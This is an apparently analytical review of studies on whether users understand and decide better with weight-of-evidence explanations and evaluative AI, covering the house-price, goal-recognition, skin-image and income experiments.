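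In 1966, Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards studied how people revise their beliefs in a task with coloured chips. Suppose one bag has 70% red chips and another 30%, and someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones from one of the bags, returning each chip after drawing it. If the two bags were equally likely at first, the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%. People in such experiments typically give a much lower figure, a tendency called conservatism. Phillips and Edwards found less bias when people answered on a log-odds scale than on a linear one.

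One plausible reason is that a probability scale squeezes strong beliefs into its last few percentage points, while a log-odds scale leaves room for them. This supports letting people state their beliefs on a log-odds scale, but it doesn't show that they would understand a weight of 1.386 printed beside a symptom.

In 2012, Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney reviewed distortions of probability and frequency across many tasks and fitted them with one formula:

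log-odds of the reported value = γ × log-odds of the true value + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p0

Here γ is a slope and p0 is the fixed point, the probability value that people report correctly. If γ is 0.5 and p0 is 0.4, people treat a true probability of 1% as about 8%, and 99% as about 89%. The straight-line relationship in log-odds supports the idea that the mind uses something like this scale. But people can still distort the quantities they represent. With a slope of 0.5, a change of 2 in the true log-odds changes the reported log-odds by only 1. The slope and the fixed point also vary from task to task, so a designer can't correct for them in advance.

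Zhang, Maloney and Xiangjuan Ren revised this account in 2020. They kept the internal log-odds scale but gave it limits that change with the task. If they are right, people may hardly notice the difference between two very large weights, because both lie near the end of the scale.

These studies concern how people represent or report probabilities, and none establishes that people can read a chart of log-odds and combine it with a prior. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues call the evidence that log-odds are easy to understand "ample", which seems too strong, but they recommend checking this with the people who will use the explanations.

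### Letting users change the weights

A user may disagree with a weight, or may think that the feature doesn't matter. The importance factors that Le and colleagues suggested can apply to any feature, not only to concepts in images. With γ_i for the factor of feature i (unrelated to the slope γ above),

adjusted total = sum over features of γ_i × woe(h : x_i)

Multiplying a weight by γ_i raises its likelihood ratio to the power γ_i. If the doctor gives the fever a factor of one half, its ratio falls from 4 to 2, and adding the halved weight to the prior log-odds gives 12% instead of 22%. That 12% is a posterior probability only if a fever is just twice as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it, or if the factor corrects for overlap with another finding, and the doctor's view of the fever's importance doesn't establish either condition.

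Importance is also only relative in this proposal. Doubling all four factors doesn't change how important each feature is compared with the others, but it would raise the patient's apparent probability from 22% to 42%. Such rescaling doesn't change how the adjusted totals rank hypotheses if the priors are equal, but it can if they are unequal.

Participants in the house-price experiments were told that construction quality, age and location were more important than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because the first three are harder to fix. That may be sensible advice for a buyer, but weights for predicting the sale price should already reflect it. If buyers care little about a bad kitchen because they can replace it, kitchens will differ little between cheap and expensive houses, and their weight will be small. A participant who reduces that weight further counts the same consideration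 twice.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the weights of evidence with a network of arguments. Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis is an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1, and links of adjustable strength show which arguments support or attack others. A program uses the initial weights and link strengths to compute each argument's final strength and rank the hypotheses.

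In one medical example, symptoms count for or against diagnoses, which count for or against treatments. If every initial weight is 0.5 and every link has full strength, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight, add evidence for or against a hypothesis, or add a new hypothesis, and the program recalculates the ranking.

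Such a network is more flexible than a bar chart, since one hypothesis can serve as evidence for another and the user can challenge any part of the network. Yin and colleagues also list principles for ranking hypotheses. For example, adding evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and equal amounts of evidence for and against should cancel. Several existing methods satisfy these principles, but it is unclear whether any of them keeps the ranking stable when the weights change slightly. Their position paper reports no experiments with users.

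Its main disadvantage is that the numbers don't refer to anything a user could check. The initial weight of a fever might represent its severity, but nothing in the clinic's records would show whether 0.5 or 0.7 is correct. By contrast, users can settle a disagreement about a weight of evidence by counting how often patients with and without the disease have a fever.

That suggests letting users contest a weight by changing the frequencies behind it, so that the result is still a posterior probability. Suppose a flu outbreak has raised the rate of fever among the clinic's other patients from 20% to 60%. The doctor enters the new rate, the weight of the fever falls from 1.386 to ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288, and the patient's probability of disease falls from 22% to 9%. She could change the prior in the same way. If half of the patients referred to her have the disease, the original four weights give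 a probability of 72%.

If a doctor adjusts the weights of evidence on the screen, the new weights describe her own assessment and no longer explain what the classifier did. EluciDebug avoided this problem by using people's corrections to update the classifier, which changed its predictions too. A hospital would seldom want one doctor's edits to change the model for everyone, so its screen would need to show the classifier's weights next to hers.

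## Whether users understand the weights

In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues watched ten machine learning practitioners use their display. They picked the ten at random from 41 people who had completed a survey after an emailed invitation. The ten had 1 to 20 years of experience. On average, they rated the importance of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7 out of 7 and their experience with tools for explaining models at 3.2. They rated their familiarity with the ideas behind the display at 3.3 for log-likelihoods, 3.2 for log-odds ratios, 2.7 for posterior class probabilities and 0.9 for weight of evidence.

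Each participant first completed a tutorial of about 40 minutes that used made-up flu patients and included questions to check understanding. The main task used a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories. (The paper describes 39,797 articles with 59 features each, but the participants' notebook lists 33,510 articles and 53 features.) Participants thought aloud while answering questions about individual predictions, such as which aspects of an article mattered most, why the model was unsure, and how to edit the article to make the model more confident. Two of the researchers had written an answer key, and an answer counted as correct if it identified the key points in any wording. Sessions averaged 1.7 hours.

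Nobody in the study used LIME, SHAP or a plain list of probabilities, so the results can show where people misread weights of evidence, but not whether they would have misread these alternatives less often.

### Seven of ten struggled with the prior

Seven of the ten participants had trouble understanding and using prior class probabilities in the tutorial. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on them, and most then ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. With such a small sample, the true rate of difficulty could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, though even 35% would be high for people who build models professionally.

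Users of weight of evidence still have to add the prior back in, so they can neglect the base rate, even though supporters recommend the measure partly as a protection against that mistake. For the clinic patient with four findings, a doctor who overlooks the 10% prior and reads the total weight as the final log-odds will think that the probability of disease is 72%, when it is 22%. A classifier that printed only "22%" would have avoided this error. With the same prior, the mistake makes disease seem more likely than not for every patient whose true probability is between 10% and 50%.

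The researchers reply that participants still correctly answered questions where the priors mattered. They suggest that people may have used the priors indirectly, for example through the class probabilities the tool displayed. They also point to an earlier study in which data scientists found SHAP useful but struggled to explain the concepts behind it.

The counts give this reply some support. Seven participants answered the questions in the second half of the study correctly, so at least four of those who struggled with priors did well there. But if they relied on the displayed probabilities, they got the right answers without doing the step that the display was supposed to teach.

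The questions may also have been too easy to expose the problem. For the article that the model assigned to "world", the probability is 0.990 with the prior and 0.997 without it, so ignoring the prior makes little difference. The prior mattered much more in the last step for the "business" article, where it contributed 1.00 to the log-odds of "business" over "social media" and the article's features contributed 0.92. More than half of the total therefore came from business articles being more common. Someone who named only the strongest feature would have missed this, yet the researchers give a feature with a large positive weight as an example of what was in the answer key.

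A harder test would hide the final probability and present cases in which the prior and the evidence favor different predictions. The study did not include such a test, so it shows that people can get useful answers from the display, but not that they understand it.

### A negative weight is not a negative value

Participants generally understood the idea of evidence for and against a class. But some thought a negative weight meant that the feature itself had a negative value, and this led two of them to give wrong answers in the main study.

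Suppose an article is unusually long, and its length has a weight of −0.7 for "business" because business articles tend to be short. A reader who mistakes the weight for the feature's value will think the article is short. If asked how to make the model more confident in "business", they will suggest lengthening the article, which would make the model less confident.

The notebook's box plots may have contributed to the mistake. The researchers had centred and rescaled each feature in the plots, so a dot to the left of zero meant a low value, while a bar to the left of zero in the explanation meant evidence against the class. Some features, such as the sentiment of the text, can also have negative original values.

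Even a reader who interprets the sign correctly can't tell from the bar alone whether to lengthen or shorten the article. They also need to know its actual length and the typical lengths in each category. LIME and SHAP also produce signed scores that people could confuse with feature values, so this misreading may not be unique to weights of evidence.

### Steps, groups and the tutorial

In the second half of the study, participants could view either one comparison with all other categories or a sequence that ruled out a few categories at a time. Seven of the ten answered correctly using the sequence. One called it a "story of how the prediction was made", and another said that without the steps they would not have given much thought to a feature group that separated two categories. The test favoured the sequence, because the researchers chose questions that only a sequential explanation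 could answer precisely.

Participants had no strong preference between weights for single features and weights for groups of features, and all of them switched between the two. Those with more machine learning experience tended to rely on single features, while those who dealt with customers answered more often in terms of groups. Some of the more experienced participants were wary of the automated sequence and also distrusted the feature groups, although the researchers had made the groups by hand. Participants most often asked for a way to switch views without rerunning code.

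People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately, including people with little machine learning experience. The researchers conclude that any such tool should include a tutorial. That seems right, though careful people may simply spend longer on tutorials and also answer better.

Some experienced participants already had ways of checking a model's predictions and didn't want the tool for their own work. They thought it would be more useful for explaining complex predictions to less experienced users. Those users would probably need more help with the prior than the practitioners did, and few customers will spend 40 minutes on instruction.

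### Explanations without the numbers

The next studies showed users sentences instead of weights. In the goal-recognition work of Alshehri and colleagues, the weights only determine which action the explanation cites. The explanation reads something like "because the agent has moved up from cell 26 to cell 17".

Their first check, published in 2023, compared the program's choices with those of three graduate students, who watched 15 partial games of Sokoban and marked the actions that best explained the predicted goal. The program fully agreed with the students on 11 of the 15 "why this goal?" questions and 14 of the 15 "why not that goal?" questions. Where their answers differed from the program's, the students tended to give the same action for both questions, so they may not have distinguished between the two as the program does.

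A second experiment measured understanding. Sixty people recruited online watched six ten-second clips, saw the goal recogniser's output, and predicted the player's goal. Half also saw an explanation. They predicted better than the other half (p = 0.05) and rated the explanations between 86 and 89 out of 100 for being understandable, satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete.

Alshehri and colleagues described this experiment again in 2024, with 65 valid participants (33 without explanations and 32 with them) and p = 0.03 for the predictions. The satisfaction ratings have the same means and standard deviations in both versions. That would be surprising if the group giving the ratings had changed, so at least one version probably contains an error. The two versions should count as one experiment.

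Neither version reports the size of the improvement. The 2024 paper gives an effect size of 0.35 (Cohen's f), but that figure was used to decide how many people to recruit. The p-value and group sizes imply a difference of about half a standard deviation, compared with the 0.7 standard deviations implied by the planning figure. A gain of half a standard deviation would be worthwhile, but the estimate is rough.

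The score also may not measure understanding. Participants saw the recogniser's answer before giving their own, so an explanation could raise their scores simply by persuading them to agree with the recogniser. In the 2023 paper, agreement with the recogniser followed the same pattern as trust.

Participants rated their trust on four items. The 2024 paper added an experiment in which 280 people judged where ships were heading and whether to send the Coast Guard. One group saw no predictions and did not rate trust. The other three saw the recogniser's predictions alone, the predictions with the evidence that the weights had selected, or both of these plus the action to expect if the ship had a different goal. The table gives p-values for each comparison with people who saw predictions but no explanation:

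| Trust item | Sokoban, 2023 version | Sokoban, 2024 version | Ships, selected evidence only | Ships, evidence plus expected action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.00 | below 0.01 |
| Predictable | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Reliable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 | below 0.01 |
| Safe | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |

For the ships, the evidence selected by the weights had no detectable effect on trust by itself. Trust rose only when the explanation also described the expected action, and the rise was modest (correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, calculated from the published test statistics). The Sokoban explanations also answered "why not?" questions. In this method, those answers normally describe the expected action, so that description may have produced the gain in Sokoban too. The Sokoban results are also weaker than they look, because the study tested four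 items without correcting for multiple tests, and none of the p-values meets a strict threshold of 0.0125.

Users were less satisfied with the ship explanations than with the Sokoban ones. Satisfaction was 64 to 69 for the selected evidence alone and 68 to 74 with the expected action added. These two kinds of explanation differed by 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

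The clearest sign that the explanations affected people's reasoning is that, in 244 written justifications, people in both explanation groups more often cited evidence against the goals they had rejected. One would hope for this from a method built on comparing hypotheses, but the researchers report no statistical test of the difference. The result also does not show whether anyone would understand a weight of 0.85.

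### No direct comparison with LIME or SHAP

A limited search found no study that showed the same people both weights of evidence and LIME or SHAP scores and then tested what they understood. The closest studies did not include weights of evidence.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well people could understand LIME and SHAP explanations and use them to predict a model's behaviour. Participants understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases close to the decision boundary, where the model is nearly undecided. Showing them cases the model had got wrong, or altered cases with a different outcome, improved their predictions, especially with LIME. Participants also wanted to know where the scores came from.

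Weights of evidence could well have the same problem near the decision boundary. When a two-class model gives the two classes equal probability, the total weight and the prior log-odds cancel. A reader who ignores the prior then sees clear evidence for one class and cannot tell why the prediction is uncertain. Most of the 2021 participants ignored or misused the prior, so these are the cases to test first.

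*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) offers a good format for such a test. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which scores a feature by the change in the prediction when that feature is removed. The researchers planned to recruit 100 members of the public and at least 50 medical students. They showed each participant four descriptions of an explanation and asked which was correct. A version for the clinic patient's fever, which has a weight of 1.386, could look like this:

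| Description | Correct? | Mistake it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fever is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it | Yes | |
| A patient with a fever is four times as likely to have the disease as not to have it | No | Ignoring the prior |
| The patient's temperature is 1.386 degrees above average | No | Confusing the weight with the feature's value |
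| A fever adds the same number of percentage points to any patient's probability | No | Treating log-odds as probability |

The second description deserves the most attention. At this clinic, a patient with a fever and no other findings has a 31% chance of disease, so she is more than twice as likely not to have it as to have it. Giving the same people a matching set of descriptions for SHAP would show whether they find it easier to start from an average prediction than from a prior.

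## Whether users decide better with the weights

In two experiments, people made better decisions when a system showed them weights of evidence for every possible answer than when it explained its own prediction. Both compared ways of presenting the weights, and neither compared the weights with LIME or SHAP scores. A third experiment, which used SHAP scores in a similar display, found no improvement.

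### Evidence for every hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that when a system recommends an answer and then justifies it, users tend to fixate on the answer and pay little attention to the explanation. They may accept a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or reject a correct one (under-reliance). Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which the system points out the most likely answers, gives evidence for and against whichever ones the user wants to examine, and leaves the decision to the user. In his example, a doctor chooses among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Miller intends this approach for important decisions that people make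 infrequently.

Weight of evidence suits this proposal because the sign of each weight shows whether a feature counts for or against a hypothesis, and because a program can compute weights for any class as easily as for the predicted one. Le and colleagues chose it for their house-price tool for these reasons. They say any classifier that outputs probabilities could replace the tool's naive Bayes model.

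### The house-price experiments

In their first experiment, 302 people recruited online judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of each house and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each one seemed. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The recommendation group (102 people) saw the model's predicted price class and the six weights for that class.
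- The hidden-recommendation group (99 people) saw the same six weights, but not the class they referred to.
- The all-classes group (101 people) could see the weights for low, medium and high, but no prediction.

The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six. In each half, the model was confident about three houses and unsure about the other three. Participants did not know any of this.

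| | Recommendation | Hidden recommendation | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The all-classes group had a better Brier score than the recommendation group (p = 0.016, effect size r = 0.20) and the hidden-recommendation group (p = 0.003, r = 0.25). By the usual convention, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large, so these gains are fairly small. The drop in over-reliance compared with the recommendation group was much larger (p < 0.001, r = 0.45). But the all-classes group rejected correct predictions more often than the recommendation group did (p = 0.001, r = 0.25), though less often than the hidden-recommendation group (p < 0.001, r = 0.39). The researchers had expected the all-classes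 display to save time, but the three groups took about equally long.

The Brier score here applies to the likelihood each participant gave their chosen answer, so giving 50% every time would score 0.25. All three groups averaged worse than that, so even the best group's confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. This was partly because the model gave a wrong prediction with high confidence for a quarter of the houses.

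We can also estimate how many houses each group got right. Le and colleagues describe over-reliance as agreeing with the model when it is wrong, but their formula counts any wrong answer about a house that the model got wrong. These can differ because there were three classes, so a participant could reject the model's wrong prediction and choose the other wrong class. If we use the formula, participants averaged 6.5 correct answers out of 12 in the recommendation group, 6.3 in the hidden-recommendation group and 7.3 in the all-classes group. If we use the verbal description, these averages are upper limits. A participant who always followed the model would have got 6 right.

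### How often the system is wrong

Few people would buy a system that is wrong half the time, and the result depends heavily on that proportion. The all-classes display reduced errors on houses the model got wrong by 21 percentage points, but increased errors on houses it got right by 7 points. The more accurate the model, the less the reduction matters. If we use the formula's definition and assume that both groups would keep the same error rates in each case, the overall share of wrong answers would be:

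| Model is right | Recommendation | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 46% | 39% |
| 75% of the time | 32% | 32% |
| 90% of the time | 23% | 27% |

The two displays lead to the same number of mistakes when the model is right about 76% of the time. Above that, recommendations would lead to fewer mistakes. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust their trust in a system as they learned how accurate it was. The threshold would also change if one kind of error were more harmful than the other. For example, missing a cancer because the system missed it too may be far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

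### What participants wrote

Le and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained each answer in their own words. They kept it separate because explaining an answer can make people think harder about it, which could have changed the results of the first experiment. After removing poor-quality responses, they coded the remaining 1,031 explanations by whether the participant had used the model's evidence or relied on the house's features and their own knowledge.

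For 10 of the 12 houses, the all-classes group used the evidence more often than the other two groups. People in the recommendation group often used the features to check the prediction, and some overruled it, for example because they thought the model had not accounted for a house's age. The hidden-recommendation group tended to ignore the weights. Nobody had told them which price the weights were evidence for, so ignoring the weights is unsurprising and the group is a weak comparison.

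People who could see the weights for every class noticed when two price classes had similar support. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, and one participant chose "medium" because the house's age counted heavily against "low". Another discounted negative weights for the kitchen and fireplaces because those features were less important.

The display could still mislead users. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium", with strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Removing the recommendation doesn't remove the model's mistakes if the weights come from the same model, and users can often work out which class the model prefers by comparing the bars. In the first experiment, by the formula's definition, the all-classes group still gave the wrong answer for 53% of the houses that the model got wrong.

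### What the comparison leaves open

All three groups in the house-price experiments saw weights of evidence, so the experiments can't show whether weights help people more than LIME or SHAP scores would, or more than no help at all.

The all-classes group also had 18 weights per house, while the other groups had six. Its advantage may have come from seeing how the three prices compared, and a plain list of the three class probabilities, which no group saw, might have provided the same benefit. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people weights and others SHAP scores, for either the predicted class or every class, and showing another group only the probabilities.

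The balanced classes also made the task easier, because participants could ignore the priors. People comparing a common disease with a rare one would have to combine the weights with the priors, which most practitioners in the 2021 study found difficult.

### Skin images

The 2025 follow-up to the house-price work, *From evidence to decision*, added skin cancer as a second domain. Participants used EvaSkan, a web application built with the *Visual Evaluative AI* tool. According to the *Visual Evaluative AI* paper, EvaSkan marks each concept on the patient's image and shows five annotated training images with the same concept, which helps users understand what an unnamed pattern represents.

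The supplement to the experiment, *Domain 2*, describes three phases. Participants first answer questions about their role and their experience with skin cancer and AI. They then make diagnoses with a recommendation interface and a hypothesis-driven one, and rate which is better on four scales from −5 (recommendation) to +5 (hypothesis-driven). Finally, an interviewer asks how they made their decisions, including whether they looked at the marked regions or at the weights. The ratings measure which interface people prefer, which may well be the one that leads them to make more mistakes.

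Some of the seven concepts may overlap, a problem that did not arise with house prices. Two are called "irregular pigmentation", and a third is "dark irregular pigmentation". If all three detected the same patch, and that patch should multiply the odds of melanoma by 4, adding their weights would multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4). A doctor who saw three bars in favour of melanoma could easily mistake them for three separate signs.

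### Ships and their destinations

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, tested evaluative AI with 275 participants on a ship-surveillance task like the one in the researchers' 2024 study. A ship might be entering a prohibited area, avoiding surveillance or switching off its signal. Each person saw two simple scenarios and four that required combining several sources of information. The system's predictions were right in half of the scenarios.

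One group saw the strongest evidence for and against each possible goal. The other two saw versions of the researchers' earlier system, which explains why it predicted one goal and not another. The researchers report that people who saw evidence on every goal decided more accurately and quickly in complex scenarios, and relied on the system more appropriately. They had also predicted that trust and satisfaction would improve, but they mention neither in their summary of the results. As in the house-price experiments, all three displays were based on weight of evidence.

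The way the system selects evidence is an improvement on the earlier version, but only partly. In one example, a car could be driving to a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. Its first two moves fit all three destinations equally well, so they have a weight of zero. As in the earlier system, the published weights are running totals, so the "Change" columns give each move's own weight:

| Move | Supermarket, published weight | Change | Park, published weight | Change |
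| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | 0.22 | +0.22 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.26 | +0.04 | −0.56 | −0.23 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | +0.25 | −0.67 | −0.11 |
| Sixth | 0.64 | +0.13 | −0.76 | −0.09 |

As evidence against the park, the system chooses the third move, which lowered the log-odds the most. As evidence for the supermarket, it chooses the sixth move because it has the highest running total, although the fifth move raised the log-odds almost twice as much. Users therefore saw evidence against a goal chosen by one rule and evidence for it chosen by another. (The printed definition also assigns each drop to the move before it, but the worked example assigns it correctly.)

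### An experiment with no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested Miller's proposal with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The study appeared in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* in 2025.

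Kornowicz trained a logistic regression and used SHAP, not weight of evidence, to sort the characteristics into arguments for and against a high income. The display included bar charts, and Kornowicz added text descriptions written by a language model because participants in a pretest had not understood the charts well. In the evaluative AI group, people had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

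| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were noisy and the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Self-rated mental effort did not differ significantly either. All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than those given no help or only a recommendation.

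Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened both kinds of evidence for all four individuals. When asked how they had made their estimates, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people working without help. Kornowicz suggests that participants may have handed some of their thinking over to the system, which is what evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

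The result may still be relevant to weight of evidence, even though the scores came from SHAP. SHAP scores on log-odds can equal weights of evidence when the two classes are equally common. Splitting at the median income should make the classes roughly equal, but the data excluded retired and unemployed people, so more than half of the individuals may have been above the median. If Kornowicz's scores explained log-odds, weights of evidence might have produced a fairly similar display. But nobody has checked this, and the experiment tested evaluative AI, not weight of evidence.

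### Experiments from 2026

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how much evidence people need before they accept an answer. The 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present in each. GPT-4 generated the assistance in advance, and the researchers adjusted it to be right 70% of the time. The assistance included no weights of evidence. One group worked alone, three groups received recommendations (with or without extra information), and a hypothesis-driven group could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

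Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the hypothesis-driven group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. To study how people decided, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which describes a person's judgments with two numbers:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate) ]

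A hit is a theme the person correctly reports, and a false alarm is a theme they report when it is absent. Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well someone distinguishes real themes from false ones. The criterion c measures how much evidence they need before saying yes.

In signal detection theory, if a person's impressions follow normal distributions with equal variances for real and false themes, the person says yes when Good's weight of evidence exceeds the criterion c times d′. A person with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, would say yes only when the evidence is at least e^1.16, or 3.2, times as likely with a real theme as with a false one. A recommendation with an explanation lowered the criterion by 0.34, which reduces that ratio to 2.3. This person's hit rate would rise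 from 25% to 37%, and their false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%.

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion significantly, by 0.19 to 0.34. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was 0.09 lower than that of people working alone, but the difference was not significant. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because it doesn't show up in accuracy. But a lower criterion isn't always worse. If real and false themes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is a weight of zero, and the people with recommendations were closer to it. In a forensic investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person, the shift would be more worrying.

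They also conclude that expertise does not protect people from this shift, because participants who knew more about the task were better at detecting themes but had similar criteria. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to doctors or forensic analysts.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking, where the evidence was text that participants could read next to the claim and the AI's prediction. People with access to this text could assess the AI's answers well regardless of the kind of explanation they were given, and explanations did not necessarily increase over-reliance. Unlike a weight, which is computed by the model that made the prediction, a source text gives users an independent check on the prediction.

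### Why the results differ

| Study | Evidence | Possible answers | System right | Effect of evidence on every hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Le and colleagues | Weight of evidence | 3 prices | 50% | Better Brier score, same time |
| Alshehri and colleagues | Weight of evidence | Several goals | 50% | More accurate and faster in complex scenarios |
| Kornowicz | SHAP | 2 income groups | 75% | No significant gain in decisions, slower than a recommendation |
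| Benk and Miller | GPT-4 output | Theme present or absent | 70% | No significant difference in accuracy, slower |

Both studies that found better decisions used a system that was wrong half the time, which gives an approach that reduces over-reliance the most room to help. The other two used more accurate systems, close to the 76% accuracy at which the displays would break even in the house-price data. The system's accuracy may be a simple explanation for the different results, though the pattern could be a coincidence because the tasks were very different. A new experiment could test this by varying the accuracy.

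The number of possible answers may matter just as much. When there are only two, weights for both add nothing to the weights for one, but when there are three or more, the predicted answer's weights don't show which other answer comes closest. Participants in Le and colleagues' study used this kind of comparison when they noticed that two prices had similar support.

Effort is a less complete explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a longitudinal clinical case study, describes how a clinician could combine evidence for and against a prediction with their own expertise, but warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Some of Kornowicz's participants had to click to see any evidence, whereas Le and colleagues' tool showed the weights for one class from the start. But Kornowicz's evidence-only group saw everything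 without clicking and did not score significantly better than people working alone. Easy access may be necessary for people to use the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

Finally, the house-price, income and word-puzzle experiments all recruited members of the public from the same online platform for low-stakes tasks, so the users were mostly not those Miller had in mind. A dermatologist knows things about a lesion that the system doesn't, and may be better at spotting misleading evidence than someone guessing the price of a house. But in earlier studies that Le and colleagues cite, radiologists who formed an opinion before seeing an AI's advice tended to use it less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. Seeing evidence for and against their first diagnosis might make them reconsider it, or they might notice only the evidence that supports it.
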